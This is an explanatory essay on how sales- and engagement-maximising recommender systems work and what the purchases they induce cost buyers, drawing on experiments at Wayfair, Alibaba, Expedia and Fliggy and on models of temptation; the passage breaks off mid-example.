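# Recommender systems that maximise sales or engagement, and what the purchases they induce cost buyers

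## What sales-driven recommenders maximise and why a sale is an ambiguous signal

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, usually by predicting how that person will behave. Online shops use these systems to suggest similar products, pick add-ons at the checkout and rank search results. Shops tune them to maximise a quantity called the objective, commonly clicks, purchases or revenue. A purchase adds the same amount to the objective whether the buyer ends up liking the product or regretting it.

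Much of the research on recommenders has treated the interests of buyers and shops as aligned. In *Economic Recommender Systems*, a review of 135 papers, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) describe the usual assumption that people who find what they want will come back, and that the business will profit from their loyalty. Their review covers systems that instead factor price and profit directly into the ranking. They write that some of these systems may not recommend what is best for users, because their designers built them around what is best for the company.

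### From catalogue to screen

The Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus has more than 25 million products, too many to evaluate individually each time someone opens a page. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes the four stages by which the company fills its row of similar items. The first stage, retrieval, gathers products that tend to appear in the same visits as the one on the screen. It uses a technique from language processing that treats each visit as a sentence and each product as a word, so that products with similar neighbours count as similar. A filter then removes anything unavailable. Next, a scoring model predicts how likely the shopper is to act on each remaining product, such as by clicking on it or ordering it. The last stage sorts the products by score, makes small adjustments for marketing rules and fills up to 16 places.

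Other companies work in much the same way. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) reviewed 228 papers on systems that companies had tried on live users, and they attribute the staged design to the need for speed. A fast, rough ranking narrows the candidates so that a slower, better model has only a few to score and shoppers don't have to wait minutes for a list.

The scoring model learns from the shop's logs. Each past display of a product provides features, such as its price, ratings and recent sales, and a label that is 1 if the shopper acted and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. A kettle purchase is labelled 1 whether the shopper compared kettles for a week or bought one on a whim.

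Before adopting a new model, a shop normally runs an A/B test. It assigns visitors to groups at random, gives each group a different version, and compares what the groups click on and buy. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the versions. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out that these tests have a weakness, because people influence one another and one group's choices can affect the other's behaviour. They add that platforms routinely run these experiments to maximise engagement (observed activity such as clicks, viewing time or return visits) and restrict outside researchers' access to the results.

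Amazon's recommender survived because of such a test. Greg Linden, one of its developers, had been told by his bosses to stop working on it because they feared suggestions would distract customers who were about to pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Linden proposed showing recommendations to some customers and not others, and showing them clearly worked better.

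### What the score multiplies

Recommenders are commonly built to maximise click-through rate, conversion rate, sales value, profit or retention. Click-through rate is the share of displays that lead to a click, conversion rate is the share of views or clicks that end in a purchase, and retention is the share of customers who keep returning. The choice of objective depends partly on who pays. De Biasio and colleagues note that a retailer earns from transactions, an advertising-funded site from clicks, and a subscription service from people who stay.

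Zou and Sun explain why shops optimise for more than clicks. A shopper may click on exactly the right product and leave because it costs too much, so shops also predict conversion, or whether the shopper will buy. A system that optimises only for conversions can end up recommending mostly cheap goods, so shops also consider gross merchandise value, the total price of everything sold. That can still favour quick sales over long-term customer loyalty, so retention has had more attention in recent years.

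A typical score puts several of these together:

score = P(click) × P(purchase given click) × margin

The result is the expected profit from showing the product once. With a 5% chance of a click, a 4% chance that the click ends in a purchase, and a $12 margin, it comes to 2.4 cents. Some shops use price instead of margin, so the score measures expected sales value. A marketplace that sells other firms' goods can use its commission. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) describes a marketplace that ranks promoted products by a weighted sum of its expected earnings from its usual cut of the sale and from the extra percentage the seller pays for promotion. None of these formulas includes the product's value to its buyer, so the purchase probability has to stand in for it.

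*PEETS* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the last factor can do. On Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, the recommender ranks add-ons such as flight insurance. The researchers held the prediction model fixed and raised the weight on price in steps. Between zero weight and the heaviest, daily add-on revenue rose 22%, from 141,725 to 173,260 yuan, while the number of add-ons sold per hundred tickets fell from 34.2 to 33.3. The average add-on sold cost about 59 yuan instead of 48. In one Beijing to Singapore booking replayed from the logs, the model rated a 60-yuan policy as more likely to be bought than a 68-yuan policy (0.34 against 0.31), but the price weighting ranked the 68-yuan policy first. The traveller had bought the 60-yuan policy. More expensive cover may well be better, but revenue would rise whether or not it was.

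Whether a recommender is trained on clicks or purchases also matters, and Weiss and colleagues tested this. They trained three scoring models on the same twelve weeks of logs, one on clicks, one on additions to the cart and one on orders, using three million product displays for each. Then, for twelve days from 30 April 2025, they randomly split visitors into four groups. Three groups each saw lists from a different model, and the fourth saw candidates ordered only by similarity. Each group accounted for about 1.8 million displays of the row.

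Compared with the plain similarity list, the order-trained model raised sales value more than five times as much as the click-trained model did, with slightly fewer clicks. The click-trained model did not even raise clicks, probably because the similarity list already captured most of what drives them. Ratings and traffic were important for predicting clicks, while recent sales and whether the shopper had looked at the item before mattered more for predicting orders. The test covered only one company over two weeks, though the company's earlier tests had results in the same direction.

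The lesson for a shop is to train its recommender on orders. Many customers probably benefit too, because an order costs money and a click is free, so an order is better evidence that someone wants the product. But Weiss and colleagues tracked each product only until it was ordered, and a lot can go wrong after that.

### Two products at the same price

Suppose a shop can recommend one of two products, each priced at $40. The numbers below are invented and cover 1,000 displays of each product.

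| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 160 |
| Shop's profit per unit | $10 | $12 |
| Shop's total profit | $1,000 | $1,920 |
| Worth to each buyer after use | $50 | $35 |
| Buyers' total gain or loss | +$1,000 | −$800 |

The bottom row shows consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price. Each buyer of A gains $10, and each buyer of B loses $5. The score ranks B first, at $1.92 per display against $1.00 for A. If the shop gives the place to B instead of A, it earns $920 more and its customers as a group are $1,800 worse off.

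People don't knowingly pay more for a product than it is worth to them, so B's buyers must have valued it at $40 or more when they chose it. That value is its decision utility, the value a buyer acts on. The $35 is its experienced utility, the value the buyer gets from the product after buying it. Sales depend on decision utility, so a sale is good evidence of benefit when the two utilities agree, and ranking by purchase probability then serves buyers well. But the logs also record B's 160 sales as successes, even though its buyers got less value than they paid for.

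A shop can lose money when disappointed customers return products or stop coming, but this corrects the problem only weakly. De Biasio and colleagues warn that recommendations tilted too far towards profit can make customers lose trust in a company. But if each return cancels the $12 profit, 77 of B's 160 buyers, nearly half, would have to return it before A earned more. A buyer who is $5 worse off on a $40 purchase may not bother to return it, and the loss of customers who drift away over the following year won't show up in a two-week test.

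Some companies do watch for harm. When Huang and colleagues compared their new ranking with Fliggy's existing rules, they also tracked complaints, cancellations and abandoned checkouts, and set in advance the largest deterioration they would accept in each. Complaints and abandoned checkouts stayed within their limits. Cancellations rose by 0.03 percentage points, but they could not rule out a rise above the limit of 0.10, so the ranking did not pass on that measure. The headline revenue figure counts sales before refunds are deducted. These checks can also miss harm, because a traveller who pays for insurance he didn't need will usually neither complain nor cancel.

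A recommender can end up working like B without anyone wanting buyers to lose money. Suppose a team tries a dozen small changes a month, such as a bigger photograph, an extra feature in the model or a heavier weight on price, and keeps those that raise profit per display. Some of these will raise profit by finding people products they like, and others will do it the way B does. The test can't distinguish between them, so over many rounds the system accumulates both kinds without any employee deciding to sell $35 products for $40. At Fliggy, the heaviest price weight brought in the most revenue, and the team used that weight in its main trial.

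### The 35% of Amazon's sales

Sales figures are just as ambiguous about what the recommender caused. The best-known number in the field is that recommendations produce 35% of Amazon's sales. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) repeats it and cites the consultancy McKinsey, as others do. The McKinsey article, *How retailers can keep up with consumers* (MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble, 2013), attributes 35% of what consumers purchase on Amazon and 75% of what they watch on Netflix to algorithmic recommendations in a single sentence. It footnotes several figures nearby but gives no source or method for the 35%.

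The number is older than that article. *35% of sales from recommendations* (Linden, 2006), a one-line blog post from December of that year, quotes the journalist Matt Marshall, who had written in a piece about a startup that Amazon attributed 35% of its product sales to recommendations. Marshall's sentence gives no method either. If McKinsey was repeating the same claim, the figure people still quote describes Amazon as it was twenty years ago.

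The larger problem is that a share of this kind usually credits the recommender with everything that follows a click on a recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who comes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a hat beside them and clicks on it. The click counts for the recommender, though somebody shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway. Such overlap is inherent in recommenders, because they pick out products that the same people tend to want.

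To measure it, Sharma and colleagues used the browsing records of 2.1 million people over nine months in 2013 and 2014. About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations. The researchers then looked for products whose traffic jumped at least fivefold in a day while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed roughly level. The extra visitors had come for the first product and showed no sign of wanting the recommended ones, so the recommendations caused any extra clicks on those products.

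Say a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and a surge adds 1,000 visits and 30 such clicks. The recommendations then cause clicks on 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other 9 come from people who would have found the product some other way. These figures are invented but close to the real result. Across more than 4,000 surges, the causal rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

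The study shows that a recommender's share of traffic can overstate its effect several times over, and a share of sales computed the same way could be wrong for the same reason. The study doesn't justify multiplying 35% by a quarter to conclude that recommendations cause 9% of Amazon's sales. Its records covered only page views, because purchases were encrypted, and people who arrive in a sudden crowd may not behave like ordinary shoppers.

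An induced purchase is one that would not have happened without the recommendation. A diverted purchase replaces another one that the buyer would have made. Both look alike in a log. Anuj Kumar of the University of Florida, who called estimates like the 35% "hard to believe", ran an experiment with Kartik Hosanagar and a large department store in which a control group saw no recommendations. As the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018) reports, recommendations raised sales of the recommended products by 9% and cut sales of the products that shoppers had first been looking at by 1.9%. Some people, in other words, had swapped one item for another. (The university also gives an overall gain of 11%, which does not plainly follow from the other two figures.)

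In the example of the shop with one place to fill, suppose that 100 of B's 160 buyers would otherwise have bought A. Each of these diverted purchases costs the buyer $15, because the buyer misses the $10 gain from A and loses $5 on B. The other 60 purchases are induced and cost buyers $5 each. Most of the harm to buyers here therefore comes from diverted purchases, which account for $1,500 of the $1,800 loss but only $200 of the shop's extra $920. The remaining $720 comes from induced purchases.

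A shop could train its recommender on only the sales its recommendations cause, instead of all sales. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) notes that some advertising systems already rank ads by the estimated causal value of showing them. This would correct the shop's estimate of what its recommendations earn, but it would not help B's buyers and might hurt them. Between two equally profitable sales, such a score favours the one the shopper was less likely to make unprompted, which may be a product they are glad to discover or an impulse purchase like the midnight kettle.

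### Ways a recommendation can raise sales

Sales may rise because recommendations match people with products that suit them better, which is the best case for buyers. Even then, higher prices can in theory leave buyers worse off. In the model of Garcia Pires and colleagues, two sellers offer the same kind of product and some shoppers know of only one. Recommending the other seller increases competition, which lowers the price. It also gives shoppers more information, which makes them surer of the product and willing to pay more, and that raises the price. In niche markets, where people differ widely in how much they value the product, the increase can outweigh the decrease. Honest and useful recommendations then make buyers worse off, and the platform can have reason to make them in these markets.

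Product B's 160 sales need another explanation, and several would fit. One is temptation, in which the recommender shows people an appealing product at a weak moment and they buy it because of its salience, meaning how strongly it stands out when they choose. The display may also change what people think the product is worth, for example by showing a generous predicted rating beside the price. A third explanation is steering, in which the platform ranks products by what it earns from them rather than by what suits the buyer, and B reaches the top because of its $12 margin. A fourth is persuasion, in which a conversational shopping assistant argues the buyer into the purchase.

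Any of these may, but need not, involve manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without the person noticing. A photograph of a good cake is a temptation, for example, but few people would call the baker a manipulator. The definition does not require intent, so a ranking selected through many rounds of testing could manipulate shoppers even if nobody at the shop meant it to.

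## Sales that come from better matches

Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, lists more than 30,000 dining chairs, and the median shopper spends about 15 minutes looking for one (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024, *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*). A given shopper probably never sees the chair that would suit her best.

A recommender that puts a suitable chair on the first page helps the buyer in two ways. It lowers her search costs (the time and effort of finding and comparing products) and raises match quality (how well the product suits her). Sales rise because some people who would have given up now find a chair worth paying for, and these purchases are induced. Other people would have bought a chair anyway and now buy one they like better, so their purchases are diverted. Both groups are better off.

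How much personal recommendations add depends on how much tastes differ. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, write the value of a product to a person as

value = (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit

In the model, quality is the same for everyone, fit varies from person to person, and ρ (between 0 and 1) sets how much fit matters. A public ranking such as a bestseller list gives buyers information about quality only, while a personalised recommendation also gives them information about fit. If quality and fit follow bell curves of the same width and the information is perfect, the formula implies that a personalised list is worth 3% more to buyers than a public ranking when ρ is 0.2, 41% more when it is 0.5, and about four times as much when it is 0.8. A bestseller list is therefore good enough for phone chargers, since nearly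 everyone wants the same things from one, but personalisation helps more with velvet chairs, because tastes in them differ.

That calculation assumes the shop never runs out of stock. If only one person can have each item, as with holiday rentals, telling everyone which ones are best changes who gets them but leaves the average person no better off. Telling people which ones suit them still helps, because they stop competing for the same few places.

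### Two years without personalisation at Wayfair

Korganbekova and Zuber switched off personalised rankings for a random share of Wayfair's customers in an experiment that covered 9 million people from January 2020 to December 2021. Customers in the personalised group saw products ranked by their own browsing history, and the control group saw bestsellers. If a shopper had clicked on blue chairs, her next visit would show blue chairs at the top in the personalised group and the usual popular chairs in the control group. First visits looked the same in both groups because Wayfair knew nothing about the shopper yet.

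Personalisation changed the lists a great deal. With it on, the median position of a top-50 chair was 74th, on the second page. The effect on sales was much smaller. Among 635,267 people shopping for dining chairs, personalisation had no detectable effect on clicks, but it raised the odds of buying by 1.4%, revenue by 2.1% and Wayfair's profit by 1.5%. Buyers also seem to have decided a little sooner, and they used the site's filters slightly less.

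Two details suggest that personalisation matched buyers with products that suited them better. Buyers in the personalised group chose products with about 6% less past revenue, as one would expect if fewer people were settling for the bestseller. They also paid 0.5% more per item, but Wayfair's profit on their purchases did not rise detectably, so the system does not seem to have pushed them towards high-margin chairs.

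Korganbekova and Zuber also report 10% fewer returns and a 2.3% higher chance of a repeat purchase, but both results are weaker than they sound.

The 10% applies only to people in the personalised group who bought a product personalised to them. In the fitted model, the return rate for these purchases is about 5.6%, against 6.1% in the control group. People in the personalised group returned their other purchases about as often as the control group did. Shoppers were randomly assigned to see the personalised lists, but they chose whether to buy from them. The lists could include chairs a shopper had already clicked on, and someone who has been thinking about a chair all week before buying it is probably less likely to return it, however the site ranked it. The margin of error on the 10% is several times wider than the one for the group's other purchases, which suggests that personalised products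 were a small part of what the group bought. If so, returns in the group as a whole hardly changed.

The 2.3% is an increase in the odds of a repeat purchase within a year. In the fitted model, the share of buyers who bought again rises from about 67.4% to 67.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Estimates for other periods between 30 and 500 days also show an increase. Korganbekova and Zuber take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people often buy one or two chairs, try them out and come back for the rest of the set. That seems plausible, but the personalised group kept seeing personalised lists, so a good later list could have led to the second purchase whatever the buyer thought of the first.

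Even so, neither measure suggests that personalisation left Wayfair's buyers with worse products, and the faster searches were probably a small benefit in themselves.

### Recommendations or none at a clothing retailer

Even a bestseller list helps shoppers somewhat. In *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, Wan, Kumar and Li compared recommendations with no recommendations at all, at a mid-sized American retailer with 35,000 products online, including clothing. The comparison was split evenly at random between two versions of the site. One showed four similar items on each product page under the heading "More options", and the other hid them.

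The retailer used a standard engine that recommended the items earlier visitors had most often viewed or bought along with the one on the page. It did not favour high-margin items or unsold stock, so this is a fairly clean test of the effect of relevance alone.

Visitors who saw the recommendations were more likely to buy. What they bought was cheaper on average and, by the researchers' measure, closer to their tastes. The effect on price was strongest in categories where prices varied a lot. The effect on fit was strongest where tastes varied a lot, as in women's clothing, which is what the model of Besbes and colleagues would predict. Recommendations also replaced other browsing. For each extra recommended product they opened, visitors opened 0.65 fewer category pages and 0.12 fewer pages of search results.

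The evidence on price is stronger than the evidence on fit. Wan and colleagues estimate a product's value to a visitor from its affinity score, which counts how often past visitors viewed or bought it along with the first product the visitor looked at. The engine uses the same scores to choose its recommendations, so people who follow recommendations will almost automatically look at high-scoring products. Visitors did tend to buy high-scoring products, so the score partly reflects what people want while they are shopping, but it doesn't measure whether they still liked what they bought a month later.

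### Seven hours at Alibaba

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, found far larger effects in an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online marketplace. They stopped the home page recommender from using personal data for some customers and left it unchanged for the rest. A 2023 article of the same title from USC Marshall, the business school where Tianshu Sun then taught, describes an even split between the two groups.

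When recommendations didn't use personal data, the click-through rate fell by 75.3%, the value of purchases by 81.1% and the number of transactions by 86%, according to CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun now teaches. The recommendations also concentrated on a much narrower range of products. Niche merchants and the customers who had most to gain from online shopping lost more than others.

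At Wayfair, a similar change moved the odds of buying by 1.4%. Part of the difference is probably due to where the recommendations appeared. Someone who has opened the dining chair page has already shown what she wants, and she will find a chair however the recommendations are chosen. On a home page, there is little besides personal data to indicate what a visitor wants. The Alibaba system had also just lost a key input, whereas a platform that could never use personal data would presumably design its recommender to work without it.

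The test's length matters even more. Korganbekova and Zuber point out that it ran for only seven hours. A customer who found nothing on the home page could have come back the next day, after the test was over. Some could have used the search box instead, which *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied in an experiment with the same number of customers. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how many purchases people would go without if personalisation disappeared for good. It also doesn't measure whether they were glad of what they bought, since few of the parcels could have arrived before the test ended.

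### Inferring what a retailer is maximising

None of these experiments directly shows what a shop is trying to achieve. The products that suit the shopper may overlap a good deal with those that suit the shop, and shops rarely publish their formulas. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2023) tried to infer one retailer's objective from its rankings.

1. Start with an experiment. A large online retailer introduced personalised rankings and compared them, at random, with a bestseller ranking that was the same for everyone. People with personalised rankings searched more and bought more.
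2. Estimate what shoppers want. Because of the random assignment, similar people see the same product in different places. If they often ignore it when it is far down the list, searching must be costly to them. Their choices among the products they do look at reveal their tastes.
3. Estimate what the ranking rewards. The researchers now have a predicted value of each product to each shopper, along with its profitability. They look for the weights on the two that best reproduce the order in which the retailer actually ranked the products.
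4. Simulate both rankings. The model of shoppers predicts what people would look at and buy under each, and the difference in consumer surplus is the estimated effect on buyers.

The third step is the least familiar, so here is an invented case. Suppose the ranking follows

score = value to the shopper + w × profit to the retailer

and the retailer earns $20 more on sofa Y than on sofa X. Some shoppers value X more than Y. If the retailer ranked by value alone, X would come first for all of them. But the data show that Y comes first whenever a shopper prefers X by less than $4, and X comes first when the preference is stronger. An extra $20 of profit can thus outweigh $4 of value to the shopper, so w is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2.

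Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov found that the real retailer put positive weight on profitability, but that its personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller ranking. The extra searching is compatible with this, because a better list contains more items worth looking at.

We can't tell from the rankings alone whether the retailer cared about its customers. People tend to buy what appeals to them, so a system built to increase purchases will rank products in much the same order as one built to give shoppers what they value. The score in the previous section, which multiplies the chance of a purchase by the margin, would also appear to give some weight to both what shoppers value and the margin. The motive makes little difference to buyers as long as the products they want turn out well.

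### Better than a bestseller list

A bestseller list is a weak benchmark, because a recommender can leave buyers better off than the list does and still cost them money by giving weight to profit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average visitor gets $10 of consumer surplus from a bestseller list, $14 from the retailer's personalised list, and $16 from the same personalised list with no weight on profit. An experiment comparing the first two would correctly find that personalisation gained visitors $4 each on average, but it would not measure the $2 they lose because of the weight on profit.

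The travel site Expedia released records of 166,039 hotel searches from 2012 and 2013, and in about 30% of them it had listed the hotels in random order. The random ordering lets researchers estimate how position affects choices and then simulate untried rankings. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, built separate rankings to maximise revenue, bookings and consumer welfare. In simulations, each of them beat Expedia's own ranking on all three measures, which suggests that Expedia could have earned more by serving travellers better.

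The three rankings had similar effects, which is good for buyers. Moving a hotel up the list wins it more bookings if it is cheap or good value, so promoting such hotels makes sense even when the goal is revenue. Expensive hotels bring in more per booking, but in Greminger's simulations this was not enough for poor-value hotels to fill the top places.

*Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) studied the same data but, as Greminger reports, found a substantial conflict between revenue and welfare. The two models treat a low position differently. In Greminger's, travellers don't know a hotel exists until they scroll down to it, whereas in the other kind of model they know about every hotel but find the lower ones more trouble to inspect. The first assumption seems closer to how people use a long list, and Greminger finds that it better fits the effect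 of position on bookings.

Compiani and colleagues also describe what a ranking built for buyers would promote. They call these products "diamonds in the rough", meaning products that are much better than they look before anyone clicks on them. A recommender trained on clicks would tend to bury them, because few people click on a dull photograph. (With data from a video-on-demand service, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, ask whether a firm's choice of recommender can hurt its customers.)

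A deeper problem with the surplus figures is that economists infer what a sofa is worth to its owner from her choices, because nobody can observe it. If she picks a $450 sofa over a $400 one, they conclude that it is worth at least $50 more to her. This method measures decision utility, so for product B from the previous section it shows a gain for every buyer, although each of them lost $5. If a retailer got better at tempting people, estimated surplus could go up. Economists can correct for mistaken choices, but they need separate evidence of how large the mistakes are.

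The Wayfair data are valuable because returns provide some evidence of how purchases turned out. But people also keep things they regret buying, especially furniture that is hard to pack up and send back. A fall in returns is therefore good evidence that fewer purchases went badly wrong, and much weaker evidence about the larger number that were merely a waste of money.

### When prices respond

An experiment of this kind also can't detect a general rise in prices. Customers in both groups shop in the same store, so if sellers raise prices because recommendations have improved, both groups pay more and the difference between them stays the same.

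In *The Personalization Paradox*, Kaye (2025) used Expedia data to train recommenders on increasing amounts of personal information, up to the price and star rating of the hotels a traveller had booked before. He then simulated what would happen if Expedia adopted them. With prices fixed, personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue. But when hotels could change their prices, the most personalised version lowered it by 5%. In that case, hotel profits rose by 4.9%, bookings fell by 4.5%, and travellers lost nearly twice as much as the hotels gained.

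A hotel shown mostly to people who will like it can charge more without losing many of them. It doesn't need to set different prices for different people, because the higher price applies to everyone. Garcia Pires and colleagues showed that honest recommendations could in theory hurt buyers by raising prices, and Kaye's estimate suggests that the effect could be large enough to turn buyers' gain from better matches into a loss.

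This result comes from a simulation and depends on hotels noticing the change and responding to it. Korganbekova and Zuber argue that Wayfair's sellers would not, since they see only their total sales and can't tell which ones came from personalised lists. Scarcity also affects who benefits. When Besbes and colleagues add prices to their model, sellers capture nearly all the benefit of better information unless items outnumber buyers, in which case buyers keep it. Travellers looking for a room during a trade fair are therefore more likely to lose that benefit to sellers than people choosing among 30,000 chairs.

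### Who ran the experiments

Outsiders can't randomise a shop's rankings, so nearly all this evidence depends on the shops' cooperation. Zuber works for Wayfair, and three of the Alibaba study's five authors work for Alibaba. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov declare no financial interest, but the retailer they studied could review the manuscript before it circulated and ask them to remove trade secrets. Wayfair keeps its margins confidential, so readers see only relative changes in its profit.

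Selective publication is a more serious worry than adjusted numbers, of which there is no sign. A company whose experiment showed that its recommender harmed customers would have little reason to let researchers publish the result. The Alibaba result was also convenient for the company, because it implied that rules restricting the use of personal data would be very costly, at a time when China, Europe and the United States were all tightening theirs.

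### When repeat custom protects buyers

The main reason to expect shops to look after buyers anyway is that they want repeat business. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov suggest, as an explanation for their results, that a retailer may do better in the long run with rankings that serve its customers, even if it could earn more today by pushing profitable products. Korganbekova and Zuber draw a similar conclusion from Wayfair, where they attribute the extra profit to repeat purchases and find no shift towards high-margin goods. Greminger adds that even a platform that cares mainly about revenue might choose the ranking that maximises bookings if the one that maximises revenue drove customers away.

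The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it can be put as a comparison. Recommending a worse but more profitable product pays if

extra profit now > drop in the chance of returning × future profit from a customer who returns

Product B earned the shop $2 more per sale than product A. If a customer who returns brings in another $50 of profit over the years, selling her B is a mistake if it lowers her chance of returning by more than 4 percentage points. If she would bring in only $5, the threshold is 40 points.

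So the protection is weak where people buy rarely, as with a mattress or a hotel in a city they will visit once. It is also weak where buyers never learn that they chose badly. The owner of an unused insurance policy doesn't know whether it would have paid out, and someone who never saw a better chair doesn't know they missed one. Even a disappointed buyer may blame the manufacturer and go back to the same shop, particularly if there is no good alternative.

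A shop also has to notice that it is losing customers, and a two-week test is too short to show this. Even over a longer period, the shop can't tell which purchase was to blame when a customer leaves after several mediocre ones. Wayfair could measure repeat purchases because it ran its experiment for two years. People also often buy furniture a few pieces at a time, and about two-thirds of Wayfair's dining chair customers bought again within a year, so it has a lot to lose by selling people chairs they dislike.

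## Sales that come from temptation and misjudged quality

People sometimes buy things they wish they had resisted, or think a product is better than it is. A recommender trained on their choices reproduces these mistakes along with their preferences, even if its operators only want to please customers.

### What people order and what they watch

People who rented DVDs by post chose which films to order for later and, once the discs had arrived, which to watch that night. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) compared these two decisions in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using records from Quickflix, an Australian rental company. Its customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted to see. On the most popular plan, they paid a flat monthly fee, had three discs at home at a time and could keep them as long as they liked. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and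 June 2006.

The researchers first scored films by how far people felt they should watch them, rather than wanted to. They had 145 volunteers rate samples of films on both counts, then used genre, age and other details to extend the scores to Quickflix's whole catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary, scored highest, and *Alien vs. Predator* was among the lowest. They estimated that the same customer would keep the documentary 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of about a day and a half.

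People also watched films in a different order from the one they had planned. When Quickflix sent a customer two films in succession, the customer returned the second before the first 13.3% of the time if the first was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% of the time if it was not. This small gap probably understates the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and could not switch the order.

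Milkman and colleagues doubt that customers delayed serious films to save them for the right mood. Customers delayed these films less as they gained experience, and people have no reason to unlearn a habit that serves them well. The researchers also surveyed 121 people who recalled returning films in the wrong order. About 65% said the more enjoyable film had been more appealing when they chose what to watch, and 31% said they had been saving the other one.

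No recommender was involved, and customers paid nothing extra for choosing *Alien vs. Predator*. But if Quickflix had trained a recommender on how quickly customers returned discs, it would have tended to rank action films higher than customers ranked them on their own lists.

### Longer sessions and smaller benefits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. In their model, an online platform, like the host, wants people to be happy but can observe only how much they consume.

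The model divides each person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four numbers then describe a session spent going through posts or videos:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time an item takes.
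- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

For the first part of the session the reflective self is interested, and the person gains v − W from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to grab the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the two parts together gives

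session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform observes only the first of these quantities. The four versions of a feed below all use v = 3 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

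In an A/B test on session length, the moreish feed would tie with the feed that holds real interest for longer, although people get ten times as much from the second feed. The very moreish feed would beat both.

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, based on experience of how visits usually go. If p rises even slightly above 0.8, the expected benefit turns negative and the person stops coming. Sessions that had grown with every change to the platform would suddenly drop from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves people with no benefit and on the point of quitting. They compare this to heavy users who one day announce they are deleting their accounts.

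Moreishness isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. If q stays at 0.5 but an item's value is 3 + p, so that it rises with moreishness, the formulas give a benefit that climbs from 4 to a peak of about 4.2 when p is 0.29, then falls to zero when p is 0.85. Over the same range, sessions keep lengthening, from 2 items to nearly 8. A platform that began with dull material would therefore be right to pursue engagement for a while, but it couldn't work out from its session data when to stop.

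Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. Content may hold people for longer while giving them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos when a short one would do. A shop could do the same by making people look through five pages to find a kettle. If none of the content strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it is about equally valuable, the content that maximises engagement is also close to the best for users. A platform can't observe these properties directly, but it can look for signs of trouble, such as longer sessions combined with fewer visitors.

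In an extension of the model, the platform shows several items at once and the person picks one. A longer row gives the reflective self a better top choice, but it also raises the chance that an item will attract the impulsive self first. If each item has a 10% chance of doing so, a row of 16 has an 81% chance. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues calculate, the row length that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the person. They also construct a case where it is shorter, so shortening the row may not help the person.

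### One tempting item in the row

Temptation can also affect which item people pick, as opposed to how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item a lasting value u, which they call enrichment, and a temptation v, which is its pull at the moment of choice (and has nothing to do with the v above). A person picks the option with the highest

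choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that lasting value gets when the person chooses. For someone with a λ of 0.4, two items might compare as follows.

| | Lasting value (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Item B | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |

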